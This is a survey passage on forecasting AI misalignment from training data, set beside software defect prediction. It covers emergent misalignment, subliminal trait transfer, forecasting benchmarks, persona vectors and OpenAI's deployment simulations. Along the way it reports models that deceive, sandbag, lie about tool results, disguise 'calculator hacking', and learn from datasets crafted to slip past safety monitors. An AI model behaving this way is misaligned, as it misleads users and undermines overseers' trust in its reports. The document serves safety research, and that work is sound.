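shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, or half of the possible increase.

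| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

All these models trained on the same 13 datasets, so the data alone does not determine the result. The two extreme values are less certain. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may come from reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method could not change an important part of most of its layers, so its low score may show only that the fine-tuning had little effect.

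Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its shift. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its misalignment, which was consistent in only 2 of 12 open models and appeared mainly above 200 billion parameters. The largest model in the table has 70 billion, so both studies could be right about the sizes they tested. However, a threshold near 200 billion is hard to reconcile with the large shift in Ministral, which has 14 billion. The studies also used different tests.

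Training length also matters, because a dataset that is safe in a short run can be harmful in a longer one. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually mastered the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early prevented misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

Cleaner pretraining data does not seem to prevent misalignment from harmful fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models that misbehaved at different rates because their pretraining data differed. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, including the models that had behaved much better beforehand.

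Forecasters also have to predict which behaviour will change. Many studies summarise misalignment as a single rate, based on eight open-ended questions from the original experiment. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, and in 68% of the pairs the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the original questions but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. A predictor trained with the single rate as its label would have learned to classify this dataset as harmless.

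### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from training data that, unlike insecure code, looks harmless to a reviewer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated their experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the model, which never received the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

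A defect predictor can give a high score to a file whose bug nobody has noticed, because long or frequently changed files tend to have more bugs. Similar measures would not single out number sequences generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats, because those sequences have the same length and format as sequences from any other teacher. Reading the sequences carefully would not reveal the preference either.

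Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depends on LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, to add to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

α controls the strength of the addition, and the rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, LoRA at rank 8 trains 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In one Qwen model, the preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank, and none of the preferences transferred when the researchers trained all the weights.

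The effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. This table shows the share of answers that named the wolf after fine-tuning at rank 32 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The share was 8.9% before fine-tuning.

| System prompt in fine-tuning | Tested with "You are Qwen" | Tested with "You are ChatGPT" | Tested with no prompt |
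|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

A company that fine-tuned the model with the ChatGPT prompt and tested it with the Qwen prompt would have concluded that it hardly ever names wolves. So a risk score for a dataset must account for the model, the training method and the prompt. Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an unstable way to pass on behaviour, which makes it less worrying in practice. However, Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose.

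### A defect predictor for datasets

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built the closest counterpart to a defect predictor for training data. Their benchmark has over 5,000 forecasting questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a particular failure mode noticeably more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

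Ten of the datasets each show one kind of bad behaviour in one subject, such as business advice that flatters the user. Language models wrote these examples, and the researchers kept only those that a safety monitor would probably miss. Six other datasets contain sound questions and answers. The remaining 16 come from two public collections of training data, and some of these 16 have bad examples mixed in, which make up as much as half of the dataset.

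To label a case, Chen and colleagues gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions about the failure mode before and after fine-tuning. Each question has one misaligned option, and the model answered it 20 times. A case counts as a failure only if it passes two tests. First, a statistical test has to find that the misaligned option became more popular across the 200 questions. With so many answers, a rise of about half a percentage point can pass, so the average rise also has to exceed a threshold:

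threshold = average benign drift + K × standard deviation of benign drift

Benign drift is how much the same model changes after fine-tuning on each of the six sound datasets. The researchers chose K for each model so that at most 5% of sound runs would exceed the threshold. If the drift averages 0.3 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.2, and K is 3, the threshold is 0.3 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.9 points. A rise of 0.7 points would then not count, even if statistically significant.

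These labels have the advantage that every case gets the same test, whereas software defect labels depend on somebody noticing a bug and reporting it. The disadvantage is that each combination of model and dataset needs its own fine-tuning run.

The forecaster uses four inputs, all available before fine-tuning:

| Input | How the researchers obtain it |
|---|---|
| α, base rate | how often this failure mode appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs |
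| γ, coherence | a language model's score for how consistently the data pushes towards this failure mode |
| B, spillover | the highest coherence score across all the failure modes |
| b, prior tendency | how often the model already picks the misaligned option |

For the coherence score, GPT-5 searches the dataset, reads 100 to 200 of its 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores the report and a sample of the data, and the researchers average five such scores. The spillover input is based on emergent misalignment, in which data that pushes a model hard towards one failure often causes others.

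A logistic regression, the same kind of model that engineers use for files, combines the inputs:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

Each input is measured in standard deviations above its average. If all four are average, the forecast is 12%. If γ and B are one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%, and if α is too, it rises to 71%. γ and B are nearly the same measurement, with a correlation of 0.97, so the regression can split the weight between them almost arbitrarily, and the negative sign on γ doesn't mean that coherent bad data is safer. Removing γ hardly changed the accuracy.

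Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on 426 questions about the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which had been used to fit it. Fine-tuning had caused the failure in 95 of these cases (22%).

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the four inputs | 0.801 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four inputs | 0.785 |
| Three leading models, shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
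| An open model fine-tuned on past cases | 0.682 |
| 17 leading models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Each model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

An AUROC of 0.80 is similar to that of code metrics in the study of 85 Java releases. The regression's probabilities were also fairly accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.134, compared with 0.173 for forecasting 22% every time. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well from the same inputs, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

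The 426 test questions come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, and six of the nine datasets are versions of one chat collection, so the test has fewer independent cases than questions. When the researchers randomly divided the models and datasets 200 times, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

Someone using the forecaster to screen data would also get many false alarms. It was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test with equal numbers of failures and non-failures. If it is about 70% accurate on each, then among 1,000 cases with 223 failures it would flag 156 failures and 233 non-failures, for a precision of 40%.

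### Data, model and failure mode

Chen and colleagues also estimated that the dataset explained 33% of the variation in outcomes, the model 19% and the failure mode 8%. The remaining 40% depended on the particular combination of model and dataset, or was noise in the labels. This supports the idea that data is the main source of learned behaviour, but a forecast based only on each factor's average effect would miss much of the variation.

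The overall AUROC combines two tasks. One is comparing failure modes for a given dataset. The other is comparing cases with the same failure mode, as a developer does when choosing between datasets.

| Inputs | All questions | Same dataset | Same failure mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.713 | 0.824 | 0.500 |
| Base rate and prior tendency | 0.736 | 0.841 | 0.700 |
| All four | 0.797 | 0.841 | 0.792 |

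The last row is slightly below 0.801 because the researchers fitted this version to less data. The base rate alone beats every leading model that the researchers asked directly, but it can't distinguish between datasets. Reading the data makes no difference to the comparison between failure modes, but it raises the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.792 when the failure mode is fixed.

The forecaster predicts differences between models poorly. Its only input about the model is the prior tendency. This input has a small effect, which comes largely from defining the label as a rise from the starting rate. For the same dataset, the forecaster would therefore give Ministral and Gemma 4 similar forecasts if they started from similar rates, although their average shifts in Domingues and colleagues' experiments were 0.565 and 0.079.

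### From forecasts to better data

Chen and colleagues also tried using the forecasts to help a language model remove suspicious examples from training data. A quarter of the examples in a prepared mixture showed sandbagging, in which an assistant deliberately gives weak help. The model found 2% of these examples without the forecasts and 21% with them.

They also filtered 1,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public collection, and removed 244. The table shows how much fine-tuning increased the rate at which the model picked the misaligned option, in percentage points, on average.

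| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Removing 244 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering helped all three models, but random removal helped GPT-4.1 more. The reductions for Nemotron and GPT-4.1 were also less than half a percentage point, which the researchers consider too small to matter.

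Multiple-choice answers may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation, so Chen and colleagues had an automated auditor hold 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each version of GPT-4.1. Another model rated, from 1 to 10, how concerning GPT-4.1's behaviour was. Fine-tuning raised the rating by 0.13 without filtering and by 0.09 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The conversations showed little misalignment to begin with, which made it hard for the filter to show an effect. It is still unclear whether good forecasts of multiple-choice answers also predict what users will experience.

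The experiments cover only fine-tuning on 1,000 example answers. Leading developers use much larger datasets and extensive reinforcement learning, and their models are far more capable than the five tested.

### Measuring data inside the model

Subliminal learning suggests that a forecaster should examine how the model processes the training data as well as the text itself. Several methods study this processing through activations, the numbers that a network computes internally from its input.

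Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a persona vector is the difference between the average activations of two groups of answers:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for flattering answers and (1, 1) for others. The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0), so the first number measures flattery. If a dataset's answers average 2.5 on that number and the model's own answers to the same prompts average 1.2, training on the dataset will probably increase the model's flattery. According to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*, this "projection difference" strongly predicts how behaviour shifts after training, and developers can use it to screen data. However, they have to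 name the trait in advance, and someone checking insecure code for programming mistakes would not have thought to measure hostility to humans.

Persona vectors may also help explain why narrow data can have broad effects. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Fine-tuning may therefore mostly change how strongly a model expresses traits it already has. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found related evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on them afterwards.

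Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, don't need a vector for each trait. They run the original model on the training examples, average the activations at the end of each example, and add that average h to the model's activations a while it answers test questions:

new a = a + α × h

The model's answers then serve as the forecast, without any change to its weights. The tests used datasets made to transmit a preference without mentioning it. The table gives the share of Qwen3-14B's answers that named each favourite.

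| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

Keyword searches and GPT-4o's reading of the data both forecast 0%, so the method detects something that inspection misses. It got the direction right in three of the four cases, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and was completely wrong about New York. The method took 10% to 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning.

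Wang and colleagues tried values of the strength α from 0 to 8 and used the best result as the forecast, but a developer who has not yet trained the model cannot tell which value is best, because there is no training result to compare the forecasts with. In one test on Reagan, raising α from 2 to 3 changed the forecast from about 18% to 0%, because the model had started to produce nonsense.

The forecasts of unsafe answers are weaker. Fine-tuning on four datasets raised Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to between 41.85% and 47.85%. The method correctly forecast an increase each time, but it put only two of the six pairs of datasets in the right order. It forecast the smallest increase for the insecure code dataset, which had the second largest.

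Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied data that pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. They predicted that features more active in the preferred answers would become more common after training. For groups of features across the whole dataset, this prediction explained 90% of the variation in what changed (R² = 0.9). For particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data, it explained 58%.

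This method can also find problems that nobody thought to look for. It showed that Dolci, a widely used public dataset, contains pairs that favour complying with unsafe requests, and the model did score worse on safety after training on it. But the R² of 0.9 comes from one model and one dataset, with prompts from the same dataset. It also measures changes in features, many of them about style or formatting, so it is not comparable to an AUROC for failures. Another attempt to predict changes in a model's values from its training data, *Where do LLM values come from*, describes its results as "somewhat inconclusive".

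All these methods need access to a model's activations, while Chen and colleagues' forecaster needs only the data and the model's answers to test questions. Chen and colleagues did not run Wang and colleagues' method on their benchmark because that method can't be applied to proprietary models. But four of their five test models have public weights, so someone could compare the two approaches on those.

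## Past failures and expected use

When a new AI model replaces an older one, the developer usually has records of how the older model failed and what people asked it. Software engineers have long used both kinds of record. They recheck files that were faulty before, and they test a program on the inputs users are most likely to enter.

### Faults that return to the same files

Kim, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007), in *Predicting Faults from Cached History*, assume that faults come in bursts. A programmer who misunderstands a function may make several mistakes in it and in the code that works with it. Their method therefore keeps a short list of suspect files, called a cache after the small memory where a computer stores data likely to be needed soon. The list usually has room for 10% of a project's files.

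Their tool, FixCache, can start by listing the longest files. Each time a developer fixes a fault, it counts a hit if the repaired file was already on the list and a miss if not. After a miss, it traces the repaired lines back to the change that introduced the fault, much as SZZ does, and adds the faulty file and the files that developers had most often changed along with it. To make room, it drops other files, such as those that have gone longest without a fault.

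hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

If developers fix 50 faults in a year and 40 of them are in files that were on the list at the time, the hit rate is 80%. On seven open-source projects, including Mozilla and PostgreSQL, the hit rate was 73% to 95% for files and 46% to 72% for functions.

Earlier faults were the most useful clue. In a related test on the functions of the Apache web server, 59% of the hits were functions listed because they had already had a fault. Another 18% were listed because a function that often changed at the same time had a fault, and 18% came from the starting list of longest functions. New and recently changed functions accounted for 5%.

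These hit rates are probably optimistic because Kim and colleagues tried many settings on each project's history and reported the best result on that same history. The best settings varied widely between projects. In a test on functions, the best limit on how many to load after a miss was 1 for one project and 841 for another. The list also changes over time, so a reviewer who followed it for a year would read more than 10% of the files. *An empirical analysis of the FixCache algorithm* (2011) reports that the hit rate generally rose over time in three of four projects, as one would expect if a longer history helps.

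A neural network has no files, so developers have to attach its failure history to something else, such as a failure mode. The base rate in Chen and colleagues' forecaster is one example. A developer can also save the prompts that made earlier models fail and try them on each new model.

### The reliability growth curve

FixCache shows where to look for faults but not how many are left. Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, addressed the second question with a formula for the number of failures m(t) that testers should expect to see by time t:

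m(t) = a(1 − e^−bt)

Here a is the number of failures that would eventually appear, and b is the rate at which each remaining fault causes one. The curve follows from assuming that failures arrive in proportion to the faults still in the program:

failures per hour = b × (a − m(t))

Testing therefore turns up many failures at first and fewer as the faults run out.

In an example from *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989), testers had seen 98 failures in 11.03 hours of processor time. The fitted curve predicted 105 failures in total, so about 7 more were expected. Musa and Ackerman write the formula differently, but their numbers correspond to a = 105 and b = 0.247 per hour.

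| Hours of testing | Failures expected so far | Still to come | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 105 | 25.9 |
| 5 | 74.5 | 30.5 | 7.5 |
| 11.03 | 98.1 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 102.4 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 104.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Musa and Ackerman expected about half as many failures per hour in ordinary use, because the testers had avoided repeating similar inputs. They also calculated a 95% upper confidence limit of 115 total failures, so as many as 17 might have remained. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) describes how the computer maker Tandem could use such estimates to judge whether software was ready to ship.

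Pai (2002), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models*, sets out the assumptions behind the curve:

- The expected total number of failures is finite.
- Every remaining fault is equally likely to cause a failure, and this likelihood stays constant.
- The numbers of failures in separate periods are uncorrelated.
- Developers remove each fault as soon as it causes a failure, without adding new ones.

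Engineers can relax some of these. Musa and Ackerman allow late repairs, provided that testers don't count the same failure twice. For programs in which some faults are much more likely to cause failures than others, they use a different curve:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λ₀θt + 1)

λ₀ is the failure rate at the start, and θ determines how quickly it falls. The curve keeps rising, so there is no finite total. Both curves require people to keep using the program in the same way.

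### The operational profile

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defines an operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In practice it is a list of the kinds of input and how often each occurs. With it, an engineer can work out how often users will encounter failures, which a count of faults does not show:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of use × failure rate in that use)

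Suppose 90% of the questions to a shop's chatbot are about tracking parcels and 10% are about refunds. The chatbot gets 0.1% of the parcel questions and 2% of the refund questions wrong, so its overall failure rate is 0.09% + 0.2%, or 0.29%. If refunds rise to 30% of questions after Christmas, the failure rate rises to 0.67%, although nobody has changed the chatbot.

Musa and Ackerman recommend choosing test cases in the proportions the profile gives, recording the processor time between failures, and testing until the fitted curve reaches the target failure rate. They measure time by how long the program runs because it can fail only while running. For a chatbot, the number of answers would serve the same purpose.

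### Why retraining breaks the growth model

While its weights stay fixed, a neural network resembles a program that nobody is repairing. For such programs, Musa and Ackerman model the expected number of failures as a straight line, m(t) = λt, where λ is the failure rate. If the chatbot fails in 0.29% of its answers, the first 100,000 answers will contain about 290 failures, and so will the next 100,000 if people keep asking the same kinds of question.

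Retraining is supposed to lower λ, as repairs do in the growth model. But the growth model assumes a fixed number of faults, and retraining can add new ones, because a new version may fail on questions the old one answered correctly. Suppose a team knows of 200 kinds of failure and removes 50 each month by retraining. Under the growth model's assumptions, the team will finish in four months. If each round of retraining also creates 40 new kinds of failure, the total falls by only 10 a month and the work takes 20 months. The team may not notice the slower progress, because nobody has found the new failures yet.

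A repair can also be partial. Training might reduce flattery from 30% of answers to 3%, but in the growth model a fault is either present or removed. Failures may also occur in clusters, because one gap in the training data can affect thousands of similar questions. And people may give a better model harder work, which changes the operational profile.

Growth curves may still suit the ordinary code around a model. The operational profile is more useful for the model itself, because a developer can measure each new version's failure rate on a realistic mix of questions without assuming anything about its underlying faults.

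### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tested this approach on ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) uses past conversations as the operational profile for an unreleased model.

They draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, they keep the conversation up to and including that message, and the new model writes the next answer. If a user asked three questions, for example, the new model might receive the first two questions with the current model's answers, followed by the third question.

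An automated audit searches the new answers for previously unseen kinds of misbehaviour. Another language model then grades each answer for known kinds, and the share of answers showing each kind is its forecast rate. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, held between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and conversations with attached files. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a tool.

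The main test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000 answers, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The forecasts for three launches had a correlation of 0.91 with the observed rates on a logarithmic scale.

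The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some categories are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

### Comparison with hard prompts

OpenAI already tests new models on Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Like a bug cache, it concentrates on places where failures have occurred. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, which gives 27 cases over the three launches.

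In 13 of the 27 cases, the observed rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of these, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

The hard prompts gave six wrong predictions out of 13, three of them in one category, extremism. No version of the model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the observed rate rose, fell and rose again. Without extremism, the simulation's advantage is much smaller, with 9 of 10 correct against 7 of 10 for the hard prompts. However, relying on a test that no model fails is a real weakness in a forecasting method.

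Hard prompts are much more likely to cause failures than ordinary ones, so failure rates on them must be converted to predict rates in real use. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating the two rates, using data from only three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had lower error than the hard-prompt estimates in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory because they corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

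### Comparison with the previous model's rate

A simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. It needs only a record of past failures, with no simulation. This table compares the two methods on six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Observed, GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Previous model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
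| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

The simulation was closer in the first three rows, and the previous rate was closer in the last three. Across all 20 categories, the simulation had lower error than the previous rate in 11, but its average error was not lower. The planned statistical test gave p = 0.66, so it provides no evidence that the simulation is better.

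That test gives more weight to common behaviours. It scores a forecast p by how improbable it makes the observed result of K failures in N answers:

error = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The simulation underestimated fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 and extremism by a factor of 3.5. But fabricated facts were about 70 times as common, so underestimating them added about 40 times as much to the error. This almost exactly cancelled the simulation's gain on lying about tools. Because the result depends so much on a few categories, the test could easily miss a real advantage.

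The simulation had lower error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI argues that large changes are the most important to forecast correctly. However, the comparison somewhat favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those 11 categories. A developer also cannot tell before the release which categories will change this much.

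A company could use both methods, taking the previous rate as the starting point and the simulation as a warning that something has changed. This would have led the company to investigate a real threefold rise in lying about tools, but it would also have suggested that calculator hacking was improving when it was getting worse.

### The error on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This was the simulation's worst forecasting error for GPT-5.4.

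To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the observed rates, because the model and the users' messages are the same. The largest errors, including this one, came mainly from a mismatch between the simulation and the real system. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated answers with different software than the real system uses, and they say they have since fixed this.

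Whether the rate rises or falls from one model to the other is easier to forecast than the rate itself, because the researchers compare simulated rates for both models. If the simulation understates both rates by half, the forecast direction stays the same.

Changes in what users ask also matter, though they had a smaller effect on the worst errors. For a typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks one model was in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, which fits Musa and Ackerman's requirement that the operational profile match actual use.

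The method is harder to apply to agents that edit files and run programs. A replayed agent needs its tools to respond as they would have at the time, but giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 tasks by coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the rate was 11.6%. A stronger judge might still be able to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones.

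### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. That is a fairly small loss of accuracy for an operational profile about two years out of date. Predictions based on WildChat were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

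Outsiders usually can't see a model's full written reasoning either, and the graders use it to detect dishonesty. Without that reasoning, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. Because WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, forecasts for other companies' models may be less accurate.

### When a test finds no failures

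Replaying conversations works only for failures common enough to appear in the sample. Suppose a model has a probability p of failing on each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. If the model then gives 10 million answers a day, up to 30,000 of them could still be failures. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

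The trials also have to reflect actual use. Rewording one question 1,000 times does not produce 1,000 independent trials, and a test on parcel tracking that finds no failures does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate for refund questions. The grader must recognise every failure.

Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations and found none in GPT-5.4. The simple rule would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000. Their limit was higher, about 2.9 per 100,000, because they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

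Even a very large simulation will usually miss the rarest failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures can still contain useful information, because some questions may have come closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast risks in much larger deployments. For each question they estimate the probability that the model gives a bad answer, then examine how the highest probability grows as the number of questions increases. They found that it roughly follows

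log(1/p) = C / n^k

where p is the highest probability expected among n questions, and C and k come from a fit to the ten riskiest questions in the test. In the following invented example, the developer measures the first two rows and extrapolates the others.

| Number of questions | Highest chance of a bad answer to one question |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
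| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

The base-10 logarithm of 1/p is 6 in the first row and 4 in the second. Each tenfold increase in questions multiplies this logarithm by two-thirds, so the next two values are 2.67 and 1.78.

Measuring a one-in-a-million chance by counting would take millions of answers. In most of their tests on dangerous information, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, by multiplying the probabilities it assigned to each successive token. This is quick, but it does not count other wordings of the same information.

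They generated 100,000 questions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the questions instead of the riskiest ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can make an unsafe model look ready for release.

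The results were better in a smaller test closer to real use, in which the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key word. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. The test covered only substances for which each of 100 sampled questions produced an answer with the key word less than half the time, since a developer would want a forecast in these cases.

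Many questions together can pose a high risk even when the worst single question poses little. If each of 100,000 questions has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is about 86%. With 1,000 test questions, the method's forecasts of this combined risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to ordinary use. They varied the instructions a company might give its assistant and asked multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. The models in all these tests are now old, and the simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test set, whereas a popular chatbot answers billions of messages.

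The small and large sets of questions also came from the same source. Real attackers change their questions when the first attempts fail, so the most dangerous question in a large deployment may be a kind the small test did not include.

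## Locating failures: modules, neurons and inputs

A forecast of how often a model will fail does not show where the failures will occur. Software teams use defect predictors mainly to locate likely defects, because a ranked list of files shows reviewers where to start. For a trained model, the list could contain parts of the network, such as single neurons, or inputs the model will probably get wrong.

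### Faults cluster in a few modules

A list of risky files saves time only if faults are concentrated. In the telephone system that Fenton and Ohlsson studied, about 20% of the modules contained nearly 60% of the faults that testers found before release. FixCache's short list covered most later repairs. If faults were spread evenly, it would have covered only about a tenth of them.

However, faults can cluster in different modules after release. Fenton and Ohlsson also found that the modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards, possibly because testers had checked those modules most thoroughly.

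Files are also convenient to inspect because people usually put code for the same job in the same file, and a reviewer can read that file, change a line and run its tests. Nobody arranges a network's weights by job, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether any part of a network can be inspected and repaired separately.

### Neuron coverage

A neuron is a simple processing unit in a network's layers that combines numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number, its activation. An early attempt to use neurons for testing was based on code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. If no test runs a line, the tests will miss any fault in it.

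Code coverage says little about a network, because nearly every input runs the same code. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that a single random input ran all the code of most of the systems they tested but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed neuron coverage. With T for the set of test inputs and t for a chosen threshold,

neuron coverage = neurons with an activation above t for at least one input in T / all neurons

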